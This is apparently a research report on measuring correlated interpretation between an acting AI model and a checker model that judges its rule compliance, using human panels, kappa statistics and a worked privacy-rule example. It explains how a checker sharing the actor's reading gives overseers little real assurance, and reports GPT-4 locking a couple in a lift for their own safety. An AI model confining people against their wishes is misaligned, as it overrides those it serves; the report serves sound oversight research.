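# Measuring agreement between two models' readings of ambiguous rules

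## Why agreement on ambiguous rules needs its own measurement

Developers of AI systems govern much of what those systems do through rules in ordinary language, such as a company's policy on customer data, a list of forbidden requests, or a set of general principles. They also use one AI model to check whether another has followed the rules. Two models that apply the same rule will agree on most situations, because most situations are easy. When competent readers disagree about how a rule applies, agreement between the models is less reassuring, because it may come from a shared reading that people consider only one of several reasonable ones. The purpose of measuring agreement on ambiguous rules is to find out how much of it comes from such a shared reading. The measurement uses the statistics of agreement between raters and takes its notion of an ambiguous rule from legal philosophy.

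### A rule with a core and a margin

H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) gives the standard example, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that a general word has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". A thing in the penumbra shares some features with the standard instance and lacks others, so deduction from the wording cannot settle whether the rule covers it, and someone has to decide and take responsibility for the decision.

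Survey data support this picture for the word "vehicle". Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, asked laypeople, law students and United States judges whether each of 25 things is a vehicle. Of the judges who answered from their own understanding of the word, all said a bus is a vehicle and 8.3% said a pair of crutches is. Each of the three groups split roughly in half on a wooden canoe. Legal training evidently does not remove the disagreement, so it is hard to attribute to careless or unskilled reading. About 5% of each group also said a car is not a vehicle, perhaps because a few people answered at random. A workable definition of an easy case therefore has to allow for a little disagreement.

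Tobia's question concerned a word, but a rule also has a purpose. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Lon Fuller's reply to Hart on this point. Fuller imagined local patriots who wanted to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller held that nobody could tell whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for. If he was right, even the core depends on purpose, and a dictionary can't be used to list the easy cases.

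Ordinary readers use both a rule's text and its purpose. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, began with a restaurant that bans dogs to spare its customers a nuisance. They asked 272 volunteers about arrivals such as a taxidermied dog and a dog so quiet that it passes for a toy. Over four studies, both text and purpose influenced whether people saw a violation, and text had the stronger effect. People who judged spontaneously gave more weight to moral considerations, while people in analytic conditions kept closer to the text. Two readers can thus know the same facts and the same words and still disagree about whether a rule was broken. A measurement needs to establish where people disagree, but it does not need to settle whether Hart or Fuller was right.

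### Cases, verdicts and readings

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) bases a score on that idea. Raters judge whether a text permits or prohibits each situation in a set, and the more they disagree, the higher the text's ambiguity score. The definitions below follow the same approach.

A *case* is a described situation to which a rule may or may not apply. A *verdict* is the answer a reader, either a person or a model, gives on one case, "permitted" or "prohibited" unless the question offers more options. A *reading* is the understanding of a rule that shows in a reader's verdicts across many cases. One verdict reveals little about a reading. Someone who lets the memorial truck into the park may be thinking of visitors' safety, or may believe that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle. We would need verdicts on further cases,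 such as a working truck that delivers the pedestal, to tell these readings apart.

The *panel* is the group of people who independently judge every case, and the *panel share* is the fraction of them who say "prohibited". A *clear case* is one on which nearly all the panel gives the same verdict. A *contested case* is one on which the minority makes up at least a certain share of the panel, which the investigator sets in advance and which is 30% here. The canoe case is contested and the crutches case is not. A case with 20% dissent is neither clear nor contested.

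The panel consists of people because a panel of language models has a serious defect for this purpose. If every model reads a rule in one way and people read it in two, the rule will appear clear, and the data won't show that the models agree where people differ. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, use a panel of models to estimate a rule's ambiguity from the spread of their judgments, and Dong and colleagues offer a version of their score with simulated raters. Such panels are cheap, and in the one domain where Dong and colleagues compared the simulated scores with scores from human subjects, the two correlated substantially.

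### When one model checks another

Suppose one model sends messages and fills in forms under a written rule, and a second model reports whether each action complied. The two models may be closely related. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method that He and colleagues describe, a copy of a model criticises the model's responses using a written principle. At a later stage, a separate model or the same one acting as critic judges which of two responses follows a principle better. Even a checker from another company may have learned from much of the same public text.

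Even a checker identical to the acting model can be useful on clear cases. The acting model may overlook a line in a customer's file, or a user may talk it into something the rule plainly forbids. In both cases, the acting model fails to apply a reading that both models share, and the checker can catch the error.

In contested cases, however, the acting model takes an action because it reads the rule as permitting it. A checker with the same reading will approve the action, and its approval gives the people in charge no information beyond what they could infer from the action itself. A model that tries to follow the rule will also mostly hold back when it judges an action prohibited, so the contested actions that reach the checker are largely those the acting model has already judged permitted. A second opinion would be most useful on these actions, which is why it matters whether the checker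 reads the rule differently.

He and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. One passenger had mentioned a deadly epidemic and a strict lockdown. A couple then got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the couple inside for their own safety. A checker that also treated infection as a worse harm than confinement would have recorded compliance.

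Agreement is not a fault in itself. He and colleagues treat inconsistent interpretation as the problem, and they revise rules so that different interpreters will agree more. If two models share the reading that the rule's writers intended, that is good, but a percentage alone cannot show that they do. Dong and colleagues cite a finding by Clifford and colleagues (2026) that different executors of the same "constitution", a list of principles in natural language, agree only 73% of the time. Whether 73% is low depends on how many cases were easy and how often people would have agreed on the rest.

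### Three causes of agreement

Two models may give the same verdict because the case is clear. For example, both give the verdict that the park rule excludes a private car, and nearly everyone else agrees. Such agreement is evidence that the models can apply the rule, but not of anything specific to them.

They may also agree because most readers lean the same way on a contested case. If 70% of the panel says "prohibited", two people drawn from it at random will both say "prohibited" 49% of the time and both say "permitted" 9% of the time, so they will agree 58% of the time. Two models that responded to the case as people do would agree about as often, without any special connection between them. If the panel is split evenly, half of all pairs will still agree.

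The remaining cause of agreement is a reading that the two models share and that people do not. Suppose a panel splits evenly on each of several contested cases about contractors, while both models treat every contractor as part of the company and answer "permitted" throughout. The cases themselves don't explain the models' agreement, since the same cases divided the people. *Correlated interpretation* is agreement between two models on contested cases beyond what the cases themselves produce among people. The definition depends only on the verdicts, so it applies whether the common reading came from shared training text, similar feedback from human raters or a common ancestor model.

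Existing experiments show why the last two causes need separating. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) tested people and models on four rules, including the park rule, in situations where text and purpose agreed or conflicted. Their first experiment compared 115 people with four models, and both text and purpose affected the judgments of people and of every model. When the investigators wrote new situations that could not have been in the training data, people relied slightly less on the text, and all four models shifted in the same direction. Two such models could agree on many hard cases simply because each responds to what people respond to.

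In the same experiment, repeated answers from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o varied about half as much as the answers of different people (standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.57 against 1.16), even though Nunes and colleagues had tuned each model's randomness to match the human spread as closely as possible. For the other two models, the difference from people was not statistically significant. If two models each give the same verdict nearly every time on a case that divides people, they will agree far more often than two people would if their usual verdicts match, and disagree more often if those verdicts are opposed. The narrow spread within each model does not show which will happen.

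We also can't assume that models' readings closely follow people's. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 hypothetical insurance disputes that 1,338 people had already judged, such as whether a car's GPS navigation system counts as an "accessory". The models' answers correlated with people's only moderately at best, and slight changes to a question's format could reverse them. Some of this difference from people might come from a reading the models share, but each model might equally differ in its own way or have no steady reading at all. Researchers therefore have to measure agreement between a given pair of models directly, on cases where the human split is known.

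### The worked example

This report compares the measures using one invented data set. The rule is "Do not share customer information with outside parties without consent." Model A handles orders and correspondence for a furniture shop under this rule, and model B checks whether each action complied. Of the 1,000 cases, 900 are clear, and the right verdict is "permitted" for 450 of them and "prohibited" for the other 450. The remaining 100 are contested and have no assigned right verdict.

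A clear case might have model A give a customer's home address to a stranger who asks for it, or tell a customer the delivery date of her own order. Contested cases look more like these two:

- A customer orders a table and types her phone number into a box marked "for updates about your order". The shop delivers through an independent firm. Model A sends the firm her name, her address and the phone number, so that the driver can ring when he arrives. Nobody has asked her whether the firm may have the number.
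- A market research company asks the shop for sales records. Model A deletes names, street addresses and email addresses from 4,000 orders and sends what is left: the date, the item and the postcode of each order. Some of the postcodes cover only a handful of houses. Nobody has asked the customers.

In the delivery case, the dispute is over "outside parties" and "consent". One reader will say that the firm is a separate company and that the customer agreed to hear only from the shop. Another will say that anyone who orders a table for delivery has agreed to whatever the delivery requires. In the research case, the dispute is over "customer information". A record without a name may or may not still be information about a customer, and a neighbour could perhaps work out who bought the bed. The panel is assumed to split on both cases. In a real study, whoever wrote a case might wrongly expect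 a split, so the panel's verdicts would determine whether there was one.

Overall agreement is a poor guide because only a tenth of the cases are contested. *Observed agreement* is the fraction of cases on which two readers give the same verdict. If A and B were both right on every clear case, their observed agreement would be 90% even if they gave opposite verdicts on all 100 contested cases, and 100% if they agreed on all of them. The contested cases could therefore change the figure by at most ten percentage points.

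Researchers first write the cases, have the panel judge them, and sort them into clear and contested. They then give every case to both models more than once, in equivalent wordings, to check whether each model's reading is stable. Next, they compute observed agreement and correct it for chance, usually with Cohen's kappa. They repeat the calculation on the contested cases alone and compare the result with the agreement between pairs of people. They also choose a measure of shared error that still makes sense where the right answer is disputed. Finally, they test whether the models' agreement exceeds people's by more than chance would produce in a sample of that size, and whether this excess is larger for related models than for unrelated ones.

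## Writing borderline cases and finding out which are contested

To get the 1,000 cases in the worked example, investigators can sample real conversations, invent situations that satisfy one version of a rule and break another, write cases that force a choice between two principles, or take one situation and change a single fact. Every method yields too many cases of one kind. The panel's verdicts then determine which cases are contested, and a panel that is too small or answers the wrong question will put many cases in the wrong group.

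### Where the cases come from

Real conversations show what users ask for. He and colleagues randomly sampled 5,000 English conversations of middling length from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between people and chatbots. They reworded 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as plain requirements on a response. Five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged compliance with these rules. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios tested. The rate of disagreement passed 85% for two rules, which required a response to recognise a right to equal treatment and to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", respectively.

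These rates are less alarming than they look because one dissenter among five models is enough to break consensus. If each model independently departed from a common verdict on 13% of scenarios, the five would lack consensus on about half of them (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Many of the conversations probably also have nothing to do with the rule. For example, a reply that corrects a spreadsheet formula expresses no desire for humanity's benefit, which one judge may call a breach while another considers the rule irrelevant. He et al. note that constitutional training methods do not explicitly check whether a rule applies to a situation. Random conversations therefore over-represent easy cases and cases outside the rule's subject. An investigator might read thousands of them before finding a borderline case such as a delivery firm that needs a phone number.

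Comparing two versions of a rule is a faster way to find borderline cases. Dong and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 pairs of policies on the same topic and asked for three short scenarios that complied with one policy and violated the other. Policies on one topic usually have similar aims, so the model had to find details on which their wordings differ. For the furniture shop, one version might forbid sharing names and contact details, and another might forbid sharing any record of a purchase. The market research case, in which model A deletes the names and keeps the postcodes, complies with the first version and violates the second.

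Two wordings of a rule may lead to different verdicts on a case even though the readers of each wording agree among themselves. The method also over-represents distinctions that a drafter has already put into words. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss ambiguities that appear only in cases no policy author would have anticipated.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, built cases from conflicts between principles. They took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in ordinary use, sampled 150,000 pairs at random, and had three models write user requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board that a move to the cloud will halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The models also wrote variants in which the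 user leaned strongly towards one of the values. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, Zhang and colleagues had over 410,000 scenarios, of which they identified 300,000 as distinct enough to draw different behaviour from models. Twelve models answered them, and on more than 70,000 the answers diverged substantially in how far they favoured each value.

In one part of the study, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether 5,000 responses complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the responses. Agreement among all three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

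In one disputed response, a model wrote a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. The o3 judge accepted it because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omission itself violated the factual accuracy requirement. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the document, not to oversight. There is no human kappa to compare with the models' kappa, so the figure does not show whether people would have disagreed about the same responses.

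Forced trade-offs over-represent insistent users and direct conflicts, which are rare in a shop's correspondence. They also reflect the tendencies of the models that write them. Zhang and colleagues found that each generating model favoured different topics, and that serious biological and chemical risks were scarce because the models often refused to write such requests. The disputes are also about whether a rule should be overridden, rather than what it covers. If an ambulance crew asks the shop for a customer's home address, the address is clearly customer information and the crew is clearly an outside party, but people may disagree about whether a duty to help should override the rule.

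A minimal pair is two cases that differ in one fact. In the delivery case, the customer typed her number into a box marked "for updates about your order". In the paired case, the box might be marked "for our delivery firm", with everything else the same. If the panel splits on the original but not on the paired case, the dispute was about consent. Dong and colleagues used a related design when they built a set of policies to mislead simple measures of ambiguity. They crossed a feature on which two groups agree with a feature on which they differ, which gave four kinds of case.

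Minimal pairs help show why a case is contested, but they over-represent the facts that the writer already suspected of mattering. A reader also tends to give both cases in a pair the same verdict, so fifty pairs provide less information than a hundred unrelated cases. An investigator who mixes methods should record which one produced each case, since a result that appears only in cases written to force a trade-off may not hold for routine ones.

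### Scoring disagreement on a case

Dong and colleagues call their ambiguity score DELTA, for Divergence Evaluation of Linguistic Text Ambiguity. Each rater says whether the policy permits a case and whether it prohibits the case. The rater's judgment, *x*, is 1 for "permits" and "does not prohibit", 0 for the reverse, and 0.5 when both answers are yes or both are no. Asking both questions helps because a policy may not address a case. In one of their examples, a policy bans using AI for homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself on course material. The ban plainly does not prohibit this, but a rater may hesitate to say that the policy permits it.

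If *m* is the mean of *x* across the raters, the disagreement on one case is

*d* = 4*m*(1 − *m*)

Two verdicts drawn independently from the raters conflict with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*), which peaks at one half when opinion is evenly divided. Doubling this probability gives *d*, which ranges from 0 to 1. When no rater is undecided, *d* is 0.36 for a 90/10 split and 0.84 for a 70/30 split, the threshold for a contested case here. The DELTA score of a policy is the average of *d* over all cases. He et al. instead use Shannon entropy, which behaves similarly. If four out of five judges agree, the entropy is 0.72 bits and *d* is 0.64.

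The score combines the doubts of single raters with differences between them, and Dong and colleagues show that it separates exactly into these parts:

*d* = (mean of 4*x*(1 − *x*) over the raters) + 4 × (variance of *x* across the raters)

Since *x* can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, the within-rater part equals the share of raters who are undecided. Suppose ten people judge the market research case: four say the rule permits it, four say the rule prohibits it, and two are undecided. Then *m* is 0.5 and *d* is 1, with a within-rater part of 0.2 and a between-rater part of 0.8. If all ten were undecided, *d* would still be 1, but the within-rater part would account for all of it.

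To a drafter, both results are signs of a poor rule. But they differ greatly for measuring correlated interpretation, because ten undecided people do not hold competing readings to compare with a model's. Researchers should therefore store each panel member's answer separately and count a case as contested only if enough people choose each side.

### Why people have to select the contested cases

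Zhang and colleagues kept scenarios on which models disagreed. This was sensible for their purpose, because disagreement helped them find faults in a rulebook. All five OpenAI models they tested failed the compliance check together in 9.7% of high-disagreement scenarios, compared with 0.7% of low-disagreement scenarios.

The same filter would invalidate a measurement of agreement. If investigators kept only the cases on which models A and B gave different verdicts, observed agreement on those cases would be zero. With three models, each case without a consensus splits them two to one, so exactly one of the three pairs agrees. Average agreement between pairs would therefore be one third, however similar the models' readings were. Using more models reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Five models answering by coin toss would agree in pairs 50% of the time overall, but only 47% of the time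 on the cases without a consensus.

Filtering for cases where the models disagree also removes the evidence of correlated interpretation, which comes from cases where people split and the models agree. Selecting cases where a panel of people splits avoids both faults, provided the panel never sees the models' answers. The panel's split doesn't determine whether A and B agree, so their agreement on contested cases can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

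Simulated raters cost less than human ones but may be an imperfect substitute. Dong and colleagues had GPT-5 invent 30 people with opposing interests and describe each in a few sentences. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answered as each of them. To validate the method, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on speech, ranging from a ban modelled on the legal test for incitement to a bare commitment to truth, and paraphrased 20 real campus controversies as cases. Ten Republicans, ten Independents and ten Democrats, all American adults, judged each policy. Across the 20 policies, the rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, where 1 would mean that both ranked the policies in the same order.

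That was much better than asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy is, but Dong and colleagues call the association moderate. It also concerns whole policies, with disagreement averaged over 20 cases. Two sets of raters could rank the policies similarly but disagree among themselves on different cases. This matters because contested cases are selected individually.

How much simulated raters disagree depends partly on how researchers set them up. In preliminary tests, Dong and colleagues found that a model asked directly to adopt an identity gave a narrow range of answers, so they added the longer descriptions. They also chose a lightweight model with its reasoning switched off, partly because reasoning tends to collapse the spread of answers. These choices are reasonable for a tool that ranks policies, but without human verdicts, nobody could tell which setting produces the right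 amount of disagreement.

Giving simulated raters personas also may not remove the risk that a rule looks clear only because models share one reading of it. A persona may change what a simulated person wants without changing how the underlying model interprets "outside parties". Simulated raters can still help find confusing descriptions before people see them, but investigators should not use them to decide which cases to leave out of the panel's review.

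### Who sits on the panel, and what they are asked

Whether a case counts as contested depends partly on who is on the panel. Dong and colleagues recommend a diverse and broadly representative sample of people with a stake in the policy. For *Statutory Interpretation From the Outside*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022) wanted to know how ordinary people understand legal texts, so they recruited 4,500 people from the United States, along with a sample of law students, to judge hypothetical scenarios. For the furniture shop's rule, the natural candidates are customers and the employees who have to follow it.

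Whether a case counts as contested can depend on the mix of groups on the panel. Suppose 80% of customers and 20% of employees think the rule prohibits the delivery case. A panel drawn equally from both groups will split evenly, and the case will be contested. On a panel of customers alone, the smaller side has only 20%, and the case falls short of the threshold. Investigators should fix the mix before they collect verdicts. They should also report each group's verdicts separately, so that readers can see which disputes are between groups and which are within each group.

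Asking the panel for verdicts and counting the disagreement is more reliable than asking whether the rule is ambiguous, because it doesn't depend on anyone's sense of how clear the rule is. In *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010) asked nearly 1,000 law students about statutes. When the students said whether a text seemed ambiguous to them, their answers depended heavily on their policy preferences, and those with strong preferences were much less likely to see any ambiguity. The bias disappeared when they were asked whether ordinary readers would agree about the text. Someone who badly wants one side to win may sincerely find the text clear.

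However, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani found in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011) that verdicts can also be biased by policy preferences. They gave more than 1,500 law students statutes and facts from United States Supreme Court cases and asked which side should win as a matter of policy. The students then had to put that preference aside and choose the better reading of the text. In one case, the defendant had sold pornographic videotapes that showed a minor, and the students had to decide whether "knowingly" in the statute meant he had to know she was under age. Between 16% and 89% chose the defendant's reading, depending on their policy preference. When other students were asked which reading ordinary readers of English would prefer, between 57% and 63% picked the defendant's, whatever their own preference.

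This result casts some doubt on the common precaution of telling participants to set aside their own views. Dong and colleagues gave this instruction and told participants to apply each policy "like a referee applying the rules of a game". Farnsworth and colleagues had given their students a similar instruction, and it did not work well. Asking about ordinary readers worked better in all four of the cases they describe, but policy preference still clearly influenced the answers in two of them, on false statements and on attorneys' fees.

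Even so, the question about ordinary readers is an imperfect replacement, because it asks people to predict what others think. In another case, the dispute was over whether a man who had offered a gun in exchange for cocaine had "used" a firearm. The students disagreed about the policy, but largely agreed that ordinary readers would side with the defendant. If panel members predict the majority view in this way, a case that divides people can look clear. The models also give their own verdicts on whether an action complies, so the human baseline has to come from the same question.

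A sensible design is to ask each panel member for their own verdict, with the referee instruction, and to ask separately whether the action ought to be allowed. A second group can then answer the question about ordinary readers for the contested cases. If the market research case splits the panel between people who approve of selling sales records and people who don't, but the second group almost entirely agrees, the dispute is probably more about privacy policy than the meaning of "customer information". Investigators may still want to keep the case, but its panel share would shift with the panel's politics.

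### Missing facts and careless answers

The panel can also split because a case is poorly described. Garner argues in *Ambiguity in Law* that disagreement alone does not establish ambiguity. Under the usual legal formula, a provision is ambiguous if it allows more than one reasonable interpretation. People can disagree without holding two reasonable interpretations, since they may have imagined different facts or some may not have read the case.

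The delivery case leaves out whether the order form told customers that an independent firm would make the delivery. Someone who assumes it did will infer consent more readily than someone who assumes it didn't, even if both read the rule the same way. Investigators can ask each panel member, after the verdict, whether any missing fact would change it. If several people name the same fact, the investigators write one version of the case for each possibility and collect fresh verdicts on both. If the split disappears in both versions, it was about the facts; otherwise, it is more likely to be about the rule.

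Earlier research that Dong and colleagues review suggests that both kinds are common enough to need separating. Chen and Zhang (2023) measured people's individual uncertainty separately from the divergence between people with different perspectives. The uncertainty often came from limited context, and adding context reduced it, while deliberation reduced the divergence. Applying one remedy to every case tended to improve one problem and worsen the other. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked people to judge whether one statement follows from another, and found many examples on which disagreement persisted even after they added context and collected more judgments. Deliberation is the wrong remedy for building a panel, because it makes the members' verdicts depend on one another and removes the disagreement the panel is meant to measure.

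Careless answers are easier to deal with. Dong and colleagues hid two attention checks among the cases, each with an instruction to tick a particular pair of answers, and replaced the 7% of participants who failed at least one. Investigators can also show the same case twice, far apart, and look for people who often contradict themselves. In a large panel, carelessness alone will rarely turn a clear case into a contested one. If a tenth of the panel answers at random, about 5% will dissent on a case that everyone else finds obvious, and dissent would reach 30% only if 60% of the panel answered at random. In a small panel, though, a couple of careless answers and some ordinary dissent can together push a case over the threshold.

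### How large the panel has to be

A panel is a sample, and its split can differ from the split in the population from which its members come. In the worked example, assume that 10% of that population dissents on every clear case and that opinion on every contested case is evenly divided. Assume also that the members judge independently. The number of dissenters, *X*, in a panel of *n* people then follows the binomial distribution. If each member dissents with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *k* dissenters is

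P(*X* = *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*.

With a panel of 10, a case counts as contested if at least three people are on the smaller side. For a clear case, *p* is 0.1, and the chances of few enough dissenters are:

- none: 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349
- one: 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.387
- two: 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ = 0.194

These add up to 0.930. The remaining 0.070 is the chance that the panel wrongly marks the case as contested, since there are almost never eight or more dissenters. Over 900 clear cases, that makes about 63 mistakes. For a contested case, *p* is 0.5, and the panel misses it if either side has two people or fewer. This happens in 2 × (1 + 10 + 45) = 112 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of ten verdicts, or 10.9%. The panel therefore correctly marks about 89 of the 100 contested cases.

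Of the 152 cases marked as contested, about 41% are actually clear, which is enough to distort any kappa computed on that set. With a panel of 30, a case is marked as contested only if at least nine people are on the smaller side. A clear case has only a 0.2% chance of drawing nine or more dissenters, which gives about 2 mistakes in 900 clear cases. A contested case has a 1.6% chance of having eight or fewer people on one side, so the panel correctly marks about 98 contested cases.

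Real cases will not all have splits of 90/10 or 50/50. The same calculation gives the chance that a panel marks a case as contested for other splits:

| True split in the population | Panel of 10 | Panel of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 80/20 | 32% | 13% |
| 70/30 | 62% | 57% |
| 60/40 | 82% | 91% |
| 50/50 | 89% | 98% |

A smaller panel can be enough when individual cases don't need their own labels. In a check with simulated raters on the campus policies, Dong and colleagues found that about 8 raters and 15 cases reproduced the full ranking of policies with a correlation above 0.9. Errors on individual cases partly cancel when a score averages over many of them.

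The larger panel costs more but is still affordable. Dong and colleagues paid each participant $6 for 40 judgments, which took a median of 18 minutes. At that rate, 30 verdicts on each of 1,000 cases would cost $4,500 before fees, compared with $1,500 for 10 verdicts on each. One person would need about seven and a half hours to judge all 1,000 cases, so they would have to do it over several sittings.

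No affordable panel can reliably sort cases whose true split lies at the threshold. At 70/30, the classification is close to a coin toss with either 10 or 30 people. Investigators can repeat the analysis with thresholds of 25% and 35% to see whether the result depends on these cases. They should also keep the panel share for every case, because the comparison with agreement between pairs of people uses the share and not just the label.

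## Obtaining each model's reading

Models A and B now judge the same 1,000 cases as the panel, each of them several times and in several wordings.

### Asking both models the same question

Both models should receive the same rule, case and instructions as the panel. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, tested AI judges of support conversations in Korean. They sent the same prompt to every model and avoided answer-formatting features that only some providers offer. The prompt defined each possible answer and told the judge to rely only on the conversation. Without such an instruction, the two models might fill in missing facts differently, as panel members can.

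If models must choose from a fixed list of answers, the investigator doesn't have to interpret replies such as "probably fine, but check with the customer". Some replies will still not match the list. When a reply was malformed, Han and Kim repeated the request once, and if that failed they counted the answer as missing. Only 20 of the 76,032 verdicts from their six main judges were missing. Claude Opus 5.5, which they ran for reference, often reached its output limit because its reasoning counted towards that limit. When the prompt asked for a verdict alone, 34% of its verdicts were missing. If a model reasons longest about the hardest cases, dropping its missing answers will disproportionately remove contested cases.

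Investigators also have to choose whether the model explains itself before it answers. In Han and Kim's study, the average Cohen's kappa between judges was 0.55 with Korean rules and 0.71 with English ones when the judges gave only a verdict. When the judges first wrote a one-sentence rationale, kappa rose to 0.64 and 0.78. The increase could come from fewer slips or from readings that converged, and the figures don't distinguish the two. A sensible approach is to use the format the checker will use in practice and try the other on a sample of cases.

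A model's rationale does not reliably show why it reached its verdict. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which introduces a system called VERDICT for matching patients to clinical trials, tested this by editing the records of patients whom language models had rejected to remove the stated reasons for rejection. Depending on the system, the models changed their decision in only 27% to 65% of cases. After correcting for edits that a clinician found faulty, the range was 24% to 73%.

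Some models also provide the probabilities they assign to possible next words. In *Not ready for the bench*, a version of the insurance study described earlier, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) added up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES" as the first word of the answer. The total shows how close a model is to the opposite verdict without the need for repeated requests. But the scales differ between models. On the plain yes-or-no question, GPT-4's probabilities for "covered" ranged from 0 to 1, while those of Ministral 8B stayed between 0.21 and 0.59, so a probability of 0.55 means different things for the two models. The first word can also differ from the answer the model goes on to give, so the researchers checked the full text too. If the model gives a rationale first, the probabilities reflect only that rationale, and repeated sampling is still needed to find out how often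 another one would lead to a different verdict.

### "Ambiguous" and "not applicable"

A model that is allowed to answer "ambiguous" will probably do so most often on contested cases, where its verdict matters most. The options given to the panel also affect the comparison. In the insurance study, people could answer "can't decide" but the models had to choose between two answers, so their verdicts are not strictly comparable.

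*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* shows how much the scoring of "ambiguous" cases can matter. Five GPT-5 judges with differently framed prompts decided whether patients were eligible for trials. A clinician reviewed 32 of the majority decisions and initially agreed with 17. After reading the judges' reasoning on the other 15, the clinician accepted four, rejected one and marked ten as ambiguous, meaning that both interpretations were clinically defensible. In several of the ten, the patient's chart did not mention something the trial required. Under a strict reading, the chart failed to establish eligibility, but staff could also check the missing fact at a screening visit.

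The researchers scored the ambiguous answers in two ways:

- **Half-credit** counts each ambiguous answer as half an agreement. This gives (21 + 5) / 32, or 81.3%.
- **Lenient** scoring counts each one as a full agreement. This gives 31 / 32, or 96.9%.

After the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble all 552 patient–trial pairs, kappa was 0.67 under half-credit scoring and 0.97 under lenient scoring. Because the sample was small, the 95% interval for the 0.67 estimate ran from 0.18 to 0.93. The researchers did not count ambiguous answers as disagreements, because the clinician had accepted the judges' interpretation as defensible. Counting them as disagreements would have put agreement at 66%.

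Lenient scoring is somewhat justified when the question is whether a decision was defensible, but it is unsuitable for measuring correlated interpretation, since "ambiguous" from model A and "prohibited" from model B do not show that they share a reading. Half-credit is more neutral, but it treats two models that both answer "ambiguous" as though each had tossed a coin. The two conventions differ by half the share of cases that receive an ambiguous answer, so if that share is 40% of the contested cases, the choice of convention changes measured agreement by 20 percentage points.

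It is simpler to make both models choose between "permitted" and "prohibited", as the panel does, and to ask separately whether the case is ambiguous. Investigators should not drop the ambiguous cases, because that would leave only the contested cases on which both models are confident.

When a rule only forbids things, "not applicable" has the same practical effect as "permitted", because an action outside the rule's scope may go ahead. Han and Kim merged "not applicable" with "met" as a check, and their main result hardly changed. But merging the answers hides some differences in reading, such as that between a model that thinks the delivery firm is not an outside party and one that thinks the customer consented.

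In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether a principle applied to a pair of chatbot responses and, if so, which response it favoured. They measured agreement on each question separately. Pairs of models agreed on whether a principle applied 82.8% of the time. When both judged that it did, they agreed on the favoured response 72.2% of the time.

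### How far the wording changes the verdict

To test equivalent wordings, Han and Kim wrote 12 criteria for the helper in a support conversation, such as asking about the client's situation before giving advice. Each criterion came in four clause structures: a plain requirement, a negated sentence, a requirement with a condition, and a requirement with an exception. The plain and negated versions had the same intended meaning, as did the conditional and exception versions. Six low-cost models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, applied every version, in both Korean and English, to 60 existing conversations translated into Korean and to 144 constructed boundary cases. Within each criterion, the boundary cases kept the helper's words fixed and changed one sentence from the client.

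Across both sets, the average kappa between judges from different providers was 0.687 with Korean rules and 0.745 with English ones (95% interval for the gap, 0.045 to 0.072). On the boundary cases alone, the gap was 0.132, more than twice as large. It was widest for negated rules, where kappa was 0.51 in Korean and 0.78 in English. Adding an example of compliance and one of violation raised agreement on negated rules but did not narrow the gap between the languages.

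When given two versions of a criterion with the same intended meaning, the judges also changed their own verdicts in 11% to 15% of cases, depending on the language and the pair of structures. The rates for individual models varied much more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed its verdict on 3.8% of the boundary cases with Korean rules, and GPT-5.4 nano on 24.3%.

Some of these changes were errors. One criterion required the counsellor to summarise the conversation in the final turn, and its negated form was that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the counsellor had summarised, but then applied the rule backwards and answered "violated". An investigator who looked only at the verdict could mistake this error for an unusual reading of the rule.

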